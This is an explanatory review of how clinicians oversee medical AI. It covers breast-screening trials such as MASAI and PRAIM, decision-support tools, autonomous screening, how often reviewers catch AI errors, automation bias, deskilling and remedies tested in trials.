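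If a clinic wants its reviewers to catch the software's errors, the evidence so far favours having the doctor commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, though not strongly. This took little extra time in the Everett trial, where cases averaged 688 seconds with the doctor first and 631 with the AI first, a difference that could be chance. But these were written cases, with the relevant facts already gathered. On a ward, the doctor has to decide what to ask and examine, and an early AI suggestion could prompt a useful question or lead the doctor to stop asking too soon.

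### One radiologist or two

In most European breast screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish trial, known as MASAI, tested whether software could decide which scans need only one reader. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe the procedure:

1. The software, Transpara, gives each scan a risk score from 1 to 10.
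2. One radiologist reads each scan with a score of 1 to 9. Two radiologists read each scan with a score of 10, and the second can see the first one's assessment.
3. The radiologists see the risk score from the start. If it is 8 or more, they read the scan once without the software's marks on suspicious areas and then again with them.
4. A radiologist clears the scan, recalls the woman for further tests, or refers the scan to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decide together.

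A person therefore read every scan. When the software failed to produce a score, as it did for 306 women, the scan went through the standard procedure. The radiologists also had instructions to recall women whose scans were in the top 1% for risk, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

Lång and colleagues analysed the first 80,020 women. Radiologists found 244 cancers in the AI group and 203 in the comparison group, or 6.1 and 5.1 per 1,000 women, a difference just short of statistical significance. The share of women recalled who turned out not to have cancer was 1.5% of those screened in both groups. Total readings, including those at consensus meetings, fell from 83,231 to 46,345, a cut of 44.3%. The results by risk score show where the software had placed the cancers:

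| AI risk score | Radiologists per scan | Women | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 |

If a programme screens 10,000 women and two radiologists read every scan, they do 20,000 readings. If the software sends 90% of scans to one reader and 10% to two, they do 9,000 plus 2,000, or 11,000 readings. That is 45% fewer, because 9,000 scans no longer get a second reading. In the United States, one radiologist normally reads a screening mammogram, so there would be no second reading to drop.

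Those 9,000 readings would have mattered when the software gave a low score to the scan of a woman with cancer and the only radiologist to read it missed the cancer. Lång and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. At that rate, the 9,000 second readings would have found about four cancers. But the software had already sent most of the scans with cancer to two readers. Among scans with one reader, radiologists in the trial found only about 1 cancer per 1,000 women, a fifth of the rate in standard screening. If the benefit of a second reading fell in the same proportion, the programme would miss about one more cancer per 10,000 women screened.

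The loss could be larger than that, because cancers with low scores may be faint and easy to miss, and a radiologist who knows a score is low may look less carefully. Lång and colleagues showed radiologists the scores partly to influence how they read the scans, hoping they would raise fewer false alarms on low-risk scans and miss fewer cancers on high-risk ones. The second readings would also have led to some needless recalls. Any loss has to be weighed against the roughly 10 extra cancers per 10,000 women that radiologists found in the AI group.

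Detection figures can't show how many cancers a programme missed, because a woman with a missed cancer gets the same result as a healthy woman. Researchers therefore count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screen and before the next one, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screen. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues in January 2026, reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the full trial's AI group and 1.76 in its comparison group. Given the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, those rates equal about 82 cancers among 53,043 women and 93 among 52,872.

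The ratio between the two interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance that the new procedure would pass if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it narrowly passed. The result makes a large rise in missed cancers unlikely, but it doesn't establish a fall, since the data are also compatible with 18% more interval cancers.

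Sensitivity rose significantly, from 73.8% to 80.5%, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. But finding more cancers at screening raises sensitivity even if some of them would never have harmed the woman. Such overdiagnosis is a particular concern with in situ cancers, which haven't spread into surrounding tissue. Radiologists found 60 of them with AI and 38 without among the first 80,020 women. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, gives final detection rates of 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without. It describes most of the additional cancers as small and invasive with no spread to the lymph nodes, and interprets them as a genuine benefit. Sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for in situ ones, which supports the panel's interpretation.

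MASAI is the strongest evidence for any of the designs here, but it tested several changes together. The radiologists did fewer readings, but they also saw risk scores and marks on suspicious areas, and the marks may have made up for cancers missed through single reading. A programme that adopted the sorting without the marks couldn't rely on the result. The trial also used one reading centre, one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and 14 of its 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience.

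### Alerts after the clinician has decided

Software can also alert a radiologist only when they are about to clear a scan that the software rates as highly suspicious. The PRAIM study (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*) examined this design among 461,818 women at 12 sites in the German programme. Two radiologists read each scan independently, and if either finds it suspicious, a consensus conference decides whether to recall the woman.

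The software, made by Vara, tags the least suspicious scans as "normal" in the radiologist's list. For the most suspicious scans, it has a "safety net". The radiologist first reads the scan without help, although they can see that it has no "normal" tag. If they judge it unsuspicious, an alert marks the area of concern. The radiologist then either changes their assessment or rejects the alert.

In the AI group, scans from 2,233 of 260,739 women (0.9%) triggered a visible alert. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of these alerts, and further checks led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. This is about one cancer for every 11 alerts, a much better yield than most warnings in hospital software. The other radiologist might have flagged some of these cancers anyway, although Eisemann and colleagues write that the cancers would have been missed without the alerts. Radiologists rejected the other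 1,156 alerts, and follow-up of those women is needed to show how often the rejections were correct.

After adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the comparison group, an increase of 17.6%. The recall rate was slightly lower with AI. This evidence is weaker than MASAI's because radiologists chose whether to use the AI viewer for each scan, instead of scans being assigned to the groups at random. Some read the "normal" scans with the AI viewer and then switched to other software for the rest. Before the statistical correction for this habit, the rates were 6.4 and 6.0, so much of the reported benefit depends on the correction. Eisemann and colleagues ran several checks that supported the correction. Vara employees were among the authors.

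A safety net can catch a cancer only when the software detects it and the radiologist misses it. It gives no warning when a radiologist wants to recall a healthy woman. It also lets the radiologist who has just made a decision reject the warning about it. In another mammography study, ScreenTrustCAD, the radiologists didn't see the AI's result while reading. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, a scan with a high enough AI score went to the consensus conference even if neither radiologist had flagged it. A group then reviews the disagreement, but it has more cases to discuss. ScreenTrustCAD also tested the AI as a replacement for one of the two radiologists. Eisemann and colleagues report that this combination found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did, with 4% fewer recalls.

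Alerts can also work in an ordinary consultation. At Penda Health's primary care clinics in Kenya, clinical officers, whose role is similar to that of nurse practitioners, see patients on their own. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses an OpenAI language model to check the notes an officer types during a visit. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports that officers had to ask the first version for advice, but the later version runs in the background and shows green, yellow or red depending on how serious a problem it detects. The change matters because a clinician who is confident and wrong has no reason to ask for help.

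One officer, Njeri, told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped her find an abnormal heart sound in an infant who "would have just gone home". A specialist confirmed a heart defect. Penda's earlier study found fewer diagnostic and treatment errors among officers who had the tool, but no significant difference in how patients said they were doing. Some of the improvement may have been in the officers' notes rather than their care, since the tool prompts them to write fuller notes.

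*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a later randomised trial of AI Consult, covering 9,691 patients who visited 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. The researchers assigned 52 clinical officers to use the record system with AI Consult and 51 to use it without. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, judged by experts. According to the medical news site ReachMD, treatment failed in 2.2% of visits with the tool and 2.0% without it, although documentation and treatment planning were better with it. NIHR Birmingham BRC, the British research centre that supported the trial, says the tool is safe and improves the quality of decisions, with no significant change in short-term outcomes.

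Most patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does, and the whole trial had only about 200 treatment failures. With so few failures, a tool's occasional rescue of a patient like Njeri's could easily go undetected, and so could occasional harm. The trial does show that better decisions on paper don't prove that patients are better off.

### Signing off an AI consultation later

In all the designs so far, a clinician sees the patient or the original scan. A clinic could instead let software conduct the interview and ask a doctor to approve its conclusions afterwards. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested this with g-AMIE, a research system from Google built on a language model. It works as follows:

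1. g-AMIE interviews the patient by text. A separate component checks each reply and removes any diagnosis or treatment advice for that patient.
2. g-AMIE writes a clinical note, with the patient's account, the findings, an assessment and a plan. It also drafts a message to the patient.
3. A primary care physician opens the note and the draft message in an interface called the "clinician cockpit", next to the full transcript, and can edit both.
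4. The physician either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. The patient receives no diagnosis until then.

The researchers tested g-AMIE in 60 scenarios with actors as patients. Two comparison groups, one of nurse practitioners and physician assistants and the other of early-career physicians, conducted the same text interviews and were also barred from giving advice. Experienced physicians reviewed the work of g-AMIE and both groups in the cockpit. Evaluators rated g-AMIE above both groups for its questioning, case summaries, diagnoses and plans, and its decisions were also better than theirs after physician review. Reviewing a case took physicians less time than whole consultations had taken in earlier research.

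The comparison probably favors the software. Clinicians don't normally interview patients by text while withholding all advice, and Vedadi and colleagues say the study likely underestimates what clinicians can do. The time saving comes from a comparison with a different study. The transcripts also came from actors, who know which symptoms they should have and can describe them clearly.

The reviewing physician can check whether the note matches the transcript and whether the diagnosis follows from it. These checks would catch an invented symptom or a poor choice of drug. A question that g-AMIE never asked is harder to notice. In an example from the study, the note didn't mention that the patient might need hospital care, so the physician would have had to think of it unprompted. A physician reading a transcript also couldn't have pressed on the sore rib of the woman who fell. To have her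 examined, they would have had to suspect that something was missing and order a follow-up visit.

This is also an AI-first design, because the cockpit shows the AI's assessment beside the transcript. To reduce the risk of deference to the AI, a clinic could hide the assessment until the physician has read the interview and written down a likely diagnosis. This would use up some of the time the clinic hoped to save.

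### When no clinician reviews the case

In 2018 the FDA authorised the first autonomous diagnostic software, IDx-DR (now sold as LumineticsCore), which screens for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. It has since authorised similar products, including EyeArt and AEYE-DS. Staff in a primary care office photograph the patient's eyes. The software either reports more than mild retinopathy, in which case the patient should see an eye specialist, or recommends another test in 12 months. In the trial behind the 2018 authorisation, sensitivity was about 87% and specificity about 90%.

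Specialists therefore see only the patients whom the software flags, and nobody reviews the others. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease. At the trial's accuracy, the software would refer 87 of those 100, along with about 90 people who don't have it. The specialist can correct those 90 errors, but the 13 patients whose disease the software missed would go home with a clear result, and their best protection is the repeat test a year later. This is acceptable only because retinopathy usually progresses slowly and many people with diabetes would otherwise not have their eyes examined at all. The same design would be dangerous for a condition that can need urgent treatment, such as a collapsed lung.

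Under a pilot that Utah announced in January 2026, software from the company Doctronic can renew certain prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. Physicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, and after that the software can renew prescriptions in that class without a physician's review. A doctor has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug, so the software's task is narrower than diagnosis. But a renewal is also a chance to notice a side effect or a new illness, and the software has to detect these from the patient's answers. Reviewing 250 renewals can expose a common fault, but probably not one that affects one patient in a thousand.

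The best evidence on leaving breast screening scans unread is a calculation by Eisemann and colleagues. They estimated what would have happened in PRAIM if every scan that the software tagged as normal had been reported as normal without a radiologist reading it. Radiologists would have had 56.7% fewer scans to read. The detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than in the comparison group, compared with 17.6% higher when radiologists read every scan, and recalls would have been 15% lower. Because radiologists did read every scan in PRAIM, the calculation can't show how a programme would perform once they stopped reading the ones tagged as normal. Still, the scenario is close to the use that Vara's new European certificate reportedly allows.

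### Whether a person should review every case

In PRAIM's AI group, radiologists read 154,891 scans that the software had tagged as normal. They sent 8,032 of these to a consensus conference because they disagreed with the tag. They recalled 1,905 women, all of whom autonomous software would have cleared. Twenty had cancer, and the other 1,885 had further tests for a cancer they did not have.

There may have been more than 20 cancers among such scans. In the comparison group, where neither radiologist used the AI viewer for the final report, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 scans that the software rated as normal. At that rate, the AI group would have had about 36. The groups weren't randomised and the numbers are small, but the gap is what one would expect if the tag made radiologists less watchful. Radiologists in the AI group spent a median of 16 seconds on a tagged scan, compared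 with 30 on a scan with no tag or alert. So requiring a person to look at every case may protect patients less than intended when that person already knows the software's answer.

A person can also use facts that the software never receives. In MASAI's single-reading group, 114 of the 440 recalls were based on symptoms that the women had reported, such as a lump. Software that analyses only the image could clear such a woman's scan, and if no clinician opened her file, her report would have no effect. A programme could handle this without having a person review every case, by sending every woman who reports a symptom to a radiologist, but its designers would have to anticipate each kind of fact that the software lacks.

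Opponents of mandatory review argue that it can waste the software's accuracy. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar, a researcher at Harvard Medical School, about a randomised study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them by one standard measure. Yet seeing its output did not improve the radiologists' average performance, because they gave it too little weight. The AI's confident results helped radiologists who were unsure, but its uncertain results made their performance worse. Rajpurkar proposed letting the AI read the cases where it is confident and leaving the rest to clinicians.

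His proposal depends on whether the software's confidence is justified for the patients in front of it. In PRAIM, the cancers among the scans the software labelled "normal" were all confident errors, though they were rare. Researchers can check whether confidence is justified in breast screening, where they have hundreds of thousands of past cases and a cancer registry, but they can seldom do this for a general language model. Everett and colleagues found that doctors with AI did no better than AI alone, but that doesn't justify removing the doctor either, because the study used written cases in which someone else had already questioned and examined the patients.

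The case for reviewing everyone is strong when an error could harm a patient within hours, when important facts lie outside the software's input, or when nobody has measured its errors on similar patients. It is weaker for repeated screening tests, where the alternative may be a long wait or no test. A programme that leaves scans unread needs a way to notice if the software gets worse, for example after a clinic buys a new mammography machine. Rereading a random sample works poorly because missed cancers are so rare. At the rates in PRAIM, radiologists would find only one or two cancers in a sample of 10,000 "normal" scans, too few to distinguish a doubling of the software's misses from chance. Counting interval cancers would give a clearer answer, but it could take two years, and the women concerned would already have been ill.

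## How often reviewers catch AI errors

When an AI output is wrong, human review protects the patient only if the final diagnosis is still right. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs for which this happens. In the experiments described here, it ranges from about 20% to about 60%, depending on the task and the reviewers' experience. Reviewers can also do harm by overriding correct outputs, so a clinic needs to know how often each happens.

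### Following, missing and rejecting

A reviewer who acts on a wrong suggestion makes an error of commission. *Black Box Warning*, a 2023 article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm) in a quarter of cases. In 10% of cases, patients received heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners they didn't need.

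An error of omission happens when a reviewer misses something because the software did not flag it. For example, a radiologist might look only briefly at a chest X-ray with no alert and overlook a small pneumothorax. Omissions are harder to study because the reviewer has no suggestion to accept or reject. Most experiments measure errors of commission, in which a reviewer accepts an incorrect suggestion.

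Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice. Researchers call this algorithm aversion or, when staff have learned to ignore warnings, alert fatigue. It can be common. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, a study from October 2026, clinicians diagnosed ear images, saw an AI recommendation and then gave a final answer. Their first answer differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 assessments. They accepted the AI's answer in 395 of these and were right in 379. They rejected it in the other 104 and were right in only 33, although the AI may also have been wrong in some of the remaining 71. Junior residents rejected the AI's answer 48 times and were right 8 times, while otology professors rejected it 26 times and were right 11 times.

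After seeing the AI's recommendation, the clinicians corrected 384 of their errors and changed 46 right answers to wrong ones. In 33 of those 46 cases, the AI's recommendation had matched their first answer, so a wrong recommendation can't explain the change.

### From catch rate to final error rate

Three quantities determine how many diagnoses are wrong after review:

- *e* is the share of AI outputs that are wrong.
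- *c* is the catch rate.
- *w* is the share of right AI outputs that reviewers wrongly override, including cases where they keep a wrong answer of their own.

The final error rate is then

**e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w**

Here e(1 − c) is the share of all patients for whom the AI is wrong and the reviewer doesn't correct it, and (1 − e)w is the share for whom the AI is right and the reviewer overrides it.

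Suppose the AI is wrong for 100 of 1,000 patients and reviewers override 2% of its correct outputs, or 18 of 900. If reviewers catch 22% of the AI's errors, they miss 78, so 96 patients (9.6%) end up with a wrong diagnosis, only 4 fewer than with no reviewer. If they catch 60%, they miss 40, and the total falls to 58 patients (5.8%).

Whether the AI helps also depends on how often the same clinicians misdiagnose patients without it. If they misdiagnose 15% on their own, they do better with the AI whether they catch 22% or 60% of its errors. If they misdiagnose 8%, they do worse with it at the 22% catch rate and better at 60%. If they misdiagnose 5%, they do worse with it at both rates.

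Reviewers improve on the AI alone only when they correct more outputs than they spoil, which means ec has to be larger than (1 − e)w. In this example, the catch rate has to be above 18%. This is harder with more accurate software, because there are fewer errors to catch and more right answers to spoil.

By the same formula, simply telling reviewers to be more sceptical could increase errors. Raising the catch rate from 22% to 60% removes 3.8 percentage points of error, but if the same scepticism raises w from 2% to 8%, it adds 5.4 points, and the final error rate rises to 11.2%. Trials of any remedy therefore need to measure how reviewers perform both when the AI is right and when it is wrong.

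### Experiments with planted errors

Researchers who want to measure how often reviewers catch AI errors need many wrong outputs, so they often plant them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Each mammogram came with a rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

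| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The right-hand column gives each group's catch rate. Experience roughly doubled the rate, but even very experienced radiologists missed more than half of the errors. All three groups did about equally well when the AI's suggestion was right, so a clinic that judged its reviewers on ordinary cases would not have seen the difference between them.

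Bad advice from a colleague might mislead a radiologist too. But Bruun, White and colleagues, in *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death*, found that clinicians gave more weight to advice about patients with advanced cancer when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than another clinician. This can be sensible if the algorithm is more accurate, but it makes the algorithm's errors more dangerous.

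Language models add a further problem because their prose is fluent and confident. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that Ihsan Qazi's group ran in Pakistan between June and August 2025. The 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training in how language models work, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and conventional resources whenever they chose. Half received unaltered recommendations, while the other half received a set in which the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six.

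Physicians who received unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those whose advice contained planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with planted errors.

These averages include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those cases, physicians in the planted-error group gave the right first-choice diagnosis in about 62% of the cases where the advice was wrong. Their catch rate was probably lower. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so some of the right answers came from physicians who had never seen the wrong advice.

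The trial shows that doctors do worse with bad AI advice than with good AI advice, but it had no group without AI, so it doesn't show how they would have done on their own. That comparison is needed to tell whether the AI's error misled the doctor or the case was hard.

### Errors that doctors and software share

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in a trial of lung pathology software, using errors the software made by itself. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, they asked eight pathologists, four senior and four junior, to diagnose 658 cases twice, four weeks apart, once with the AI's prediction and once without, in random order. For each case, the pathologists answered one of four questions, such as whether a tumour had started in the lung or spread there from elsewhere.

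Accuracy rose from 83.2% without AI to 91.7% with it, and all eight pathologists improved. The pairs of readings can be sorted by whether the AI was right and whether the pathologist had been right alone:

| AI prediction | Final diagnosis | Pathologist right alone | Pathologist wrong alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 22 | 4 | 26 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 12 | 82 | 94 |
| Right | Right | 4,327 | 473 | 4,800 |
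| Right | Wrong | 20 | 324 | 344 |

The AI was wrong in 120 readings, and the final diagnosis was right in 26 of them, a catch rate of 21.7%. In 93 of the others, the pathologist's diagnosis matched the AI's wrong prediction. These matches overstate automation bias, because in 81 of them the same pathologist had already been wrong without the AI. In the other 12, the AI's error replaced a right diagnosis.

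Working alone, pathologists were right in only 34 of these 120 readings, a catch rate of 28%. Seeing the AI's prediction lowered the rate to 22%. Pathologists working alone were right in 83% of all cases, so they would have been right in about 100 of these 120 readings if their errors had been unrelated to the AI's. Most of the AI's errors got through because the cases were hard for people too. The pathologists and the software were looking at the same slides, and with only two possible answers, they gave the same answer whenever both were wrong.

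Reviewers are more likely to catch errors they share with the software if they have information it didn't have, such as another stain of the same tissue or the patient's answer to a question. Persuading doctors to trust the software less does little about these errors. A second pathologist who looks at the same slide and the same prediction provides only a partly independent check. When the eight reviewers used the AI, their agreement rose from 0.55 to 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement, partly because they converged on its errors as well as its right answers.

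The 21.7% figure is rough because the 120 readings come from just 15 cases, each read by eight people. They caught the error in 13 of 24 readings when distinguishing primary tumours from metastases in biopsies, but in only 2 of 24 when identifying the type of lung cancer.

In this trial, most of the wrong final diagnoses (344 of 438) came from rejecting a correct AI prediction rather than accepting a wrong one. In the formula, e was 2.3%, c was 21.7% and w was 6.7%, giving a final error rate of 8.3%. This is about half the pathologists' own rate of 16.8% but more than three times the AI's. Even if the pathologists had caught every AI error, the final rate would still have been 6.5%.

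This doesn't mean the AI should work alone. It was very accurate on these four narrow questions, but when Guo and colleagues used the same model to predict whether cancer had spread to the lymph nodes, it wrongly predicted spread in 95 of 300 patients who had none. A pathologist who had learned to defer to the model on the four earlier questions would be poorly prepared to catch these errors.

### Learning from patients' outcomes

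*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians notice an AI's errors when they see their patients' results. Its two experiments included 223 physicians recruited online, who each treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and half less sensitive, but the drug worked equally well in both groups. After each decision to treat or not, the physician learned whether the patient had recovered.

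In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians treated 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. At the end they rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for patients labelled highly sensitive and 51 for the others, although the correct rating for both groups was 50.

The physicians' treatment choices helped make the labels look right. At those treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with only about 14 of the 30 others, because fewer of the others received a drug that worked. To discover the error, a physician had to compare recovery rates among treated patients in the two groups, rather than total recoveries.

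In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians still gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the "less sensitive" patients, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2 respectively, when the correct rating was zero. Each physician left an average of about 19 "less sensitive" patients untreated, and about 13 of those would have recovered, so the physicians had evidence against the drug.

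Vinas and colleagues accept that the physicians in their study may have been sensible to defer to the only expert information they had. The physicians had no patient histories and no experience of the disease, and nobody told them whether the AI had been validated. But they also misjudged how well the drug worked, which they could have learned from the recoveries alone. Doctors usually have much poorer evidence in real care. A radiologist may never hear what happened to a patient, and doctors rarely see 60 similar cases with immediate results, so a clinic can't count on its doctors to discover from experience that a program is wrong.

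### How far the experiments apply to practice

Most of these doctors worked on written or invented cases. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* makes the same point about the randomised evidence on language models in general. A doctor with a real patient can ask another question or order another test, and has more reason to be careful, but also has less time and more interruptions. It isn't obvious whether the advantages or the disadvantages affect the catch rate more.

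The little evidence from real care is mixed. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a deployment in which 67 of 115 actively harmful AI recommendations reached the final clinical record. Clinicians kept out the other 42%, which is within the range found in experiments, although a harmful line in a record doesn't always harm the patient. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real consultations in which a statistical classifier couldn't distinguish notes by physicians who had the chatbot's help from notes by those who didn't. This suggests that physicians didn't copy the chatbot's output wholesale, but it is little guide to the catch rate because the trial wasn't designed to test responses to wrong advice.

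Planted errors are also far more common than real ones. In the Pakistani trial, half of the recommendations given to physicians in the altered group were wrong, compared with 2.3% in the lung trial. The 14-point fall in that group's scores therefore greatly overstates the harm to expect from ordinary use. If the two groups did equally well when the advice was sound, as assumed earlier, each wrong recommendation lowered the chance of a correct first-choice diagnosis by about 29 percentage points. If 5% of recommendations were wrong, the average loss would be about 1.4 points, and good advice in the other 95% could easily outweigh it. Newer models that make fewer errors than ChatGPT-4o would reduce the loss further.

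The catch rate in these experiments may be higher or lower than in practice. Doctors who meet an error in every second case may become suspicious and catch more than they would in practice, where they can stop checking after months of good advice. But researchers choose which errors to plant, and may pick unusually plausible ones. The lung trial avoids both problems by studying natural errors, but it has only 15 cases in which the AI was wrong. Any study of natural errors will have few to examine, and fewer as the software improves.

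Short experiments also miss changes in behaviour over time. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that assist people, more than half of them in medicine, and found that only 51 addressed such changes. They divide a tool's overall effect into an immediate effect, which is the difference it makes on first use, and a habituation effect, which is the further change once the person has used it on every earlier case. If a tool raises doctors' accuracy by 5 points on first use but habituation lowers it by 8, they end up 3 points less accurate than without it, even though a one-day trial would have shown an improvement.

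The catch rate is also limited because it counts only the final diagnosis. Chen and colleagues gave seven AI systems the evidence from 96 hospital admissions for heart problems, in the order doctors could have known it. Among runs that ended with an acceptable diagnosis, 55.2% included at least one decision that could have caused moderate or severe harm. Often the system left out an urgent step or settled on an answer too early. No patient received this advice, but a reviewer who checked only the final diagnosis would have missed these decisions.

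### Loss of skill

The lung trial showed that a reviewer's ability to diagnose without help limits how many errors they can catch. Relying on software may weaken that ability. Wang and Baiocchi call this the skilling effect, which is the difference between how someone performs without the tool after long use and how they would have performed if they had never used it.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out these growths. It compares only examinations done without the AI, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients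 before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

That means growths were found in about six fewer patients in every hundred, and missed growths can become cancers. But the study was observational. The centres continued to use AI for some patients and not others, and the patients examined without it may have changed in ways the researchers couldn't fully adjust for. Workload may also have changed. The result is a good reason to test for loss of skill, but it is weak evidence of how large that loss usually is.

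Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial design that could settle the question. Researchers would randomly assign some clinicians to use the tool throughout and others never to use it, while the rest would start or stop at different times. They could then compare how well clinicians work after losing the tool with how well their colleagues work without ever having had it.

Loss of skill would lower c in the formula and could raise w, because a doctor who is less sure of the right diagnosis is worse at telling good advice from bad. It would also raise clinicians' error rate when the software is switched off, which would make the software look more useful in a before-and-after comparison.

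### Remedies with trial support

The most direct test of a remedy comes from Qazi's group. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained physicians six written cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate and clinically significant errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw two cues:

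- a statement of how accurate ChatGPT had been on benchmark tests, to give them a realistic expectation;
- an accuracy rating for the recommendation in front of them, with a red, amber or green light, based on the average rating from three language models of different families.

Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the cues together, so it can't show whether the general accuracy figure contributed. The overall score also combines cases with good and bad advice, so it doesn't show whether the lights led physicians to reject good advice, which a clinic would want to know.

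Tests with planted errors may overstate the benefit of this remedy in particular, because the other models have no special tendency to make a mistake that a researcher inserted into ChatGPT's answer. If ChatGPT gets a hard case wrong by itself, the other models may make the same mistake and show a green light, much as the pathologists often shared the lung software's errors. A trial with natural errors would show how much of the benefit remains.

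Explanations have a more mixed record. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023), 457 clinicians diagnosed written cases of acute respiratory failure. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points from a baseline of 73%. When the model also showed which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced it, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two drops could have been due to chance. The highlighted areas were often irrelevant to the disease, which could have warned the clinicians, but on average the highlighting did not help them much.

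*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 real cases. Some had no AI, and the others saw GPT-4's answer in one of three formats. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those with no AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation.

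Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the model's step-by-step reasoning helps doctors spot its errors, but their figures on wrong answers don't clearly support this. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis in 30.4% of cases when it came with step-by-step reasoning, and in 25.0% to 30.6% when it came with almost none. GPT-4 was also right in 16 of the 20 cases when it wrote out its reasoning, compared with 15 otherwise, which explains part of the advantage. An analysis that adjusted for whether the model was right still favoured the reasoning, so it may help doctors in another way, such as by persuading them to accept correct advice.

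The third format, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, did worst. When the top diagnosis was wrong, radiologists chose it anyway in 63% to 80% of cases. A list that the software has already ranked may give the impression that someone has considered the alternatives and ruled them out, whereas doctors learn to list alternatives to prompt second thoughts.

Training is the easiest remedy for hospitals to adopt, but the Qazi group's two trials don't show how much it helps, because every physician in them had completed 20 hours of it. The planted errors still misled some of these physicians, so that much training isn't enough protection. Randomised comparisons give some support to having doctors commit to an answer before they see the AI's, but they don't yet show how much this raises the catch rate.

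If the software will keep giving advice about the same patient, how a reviewer corrects an error may matter. Chen and colleagues responded to 150 first errors by either telling the AI system only to reconsider or telling it what was wrong, what to do instead and why. The full corrections resolved 73.6% of the errors, and the bare rejections resolved 24.8%. But new and potentially unsafe advice followed 30.2% of the full corrections and 19.7% of the rejections. The experiment tested software rather than doctors working with it, so the benefit of full corrections to patients is unproven, but the results suggest that reviewers should keep checking the software's advice after a successful correction.

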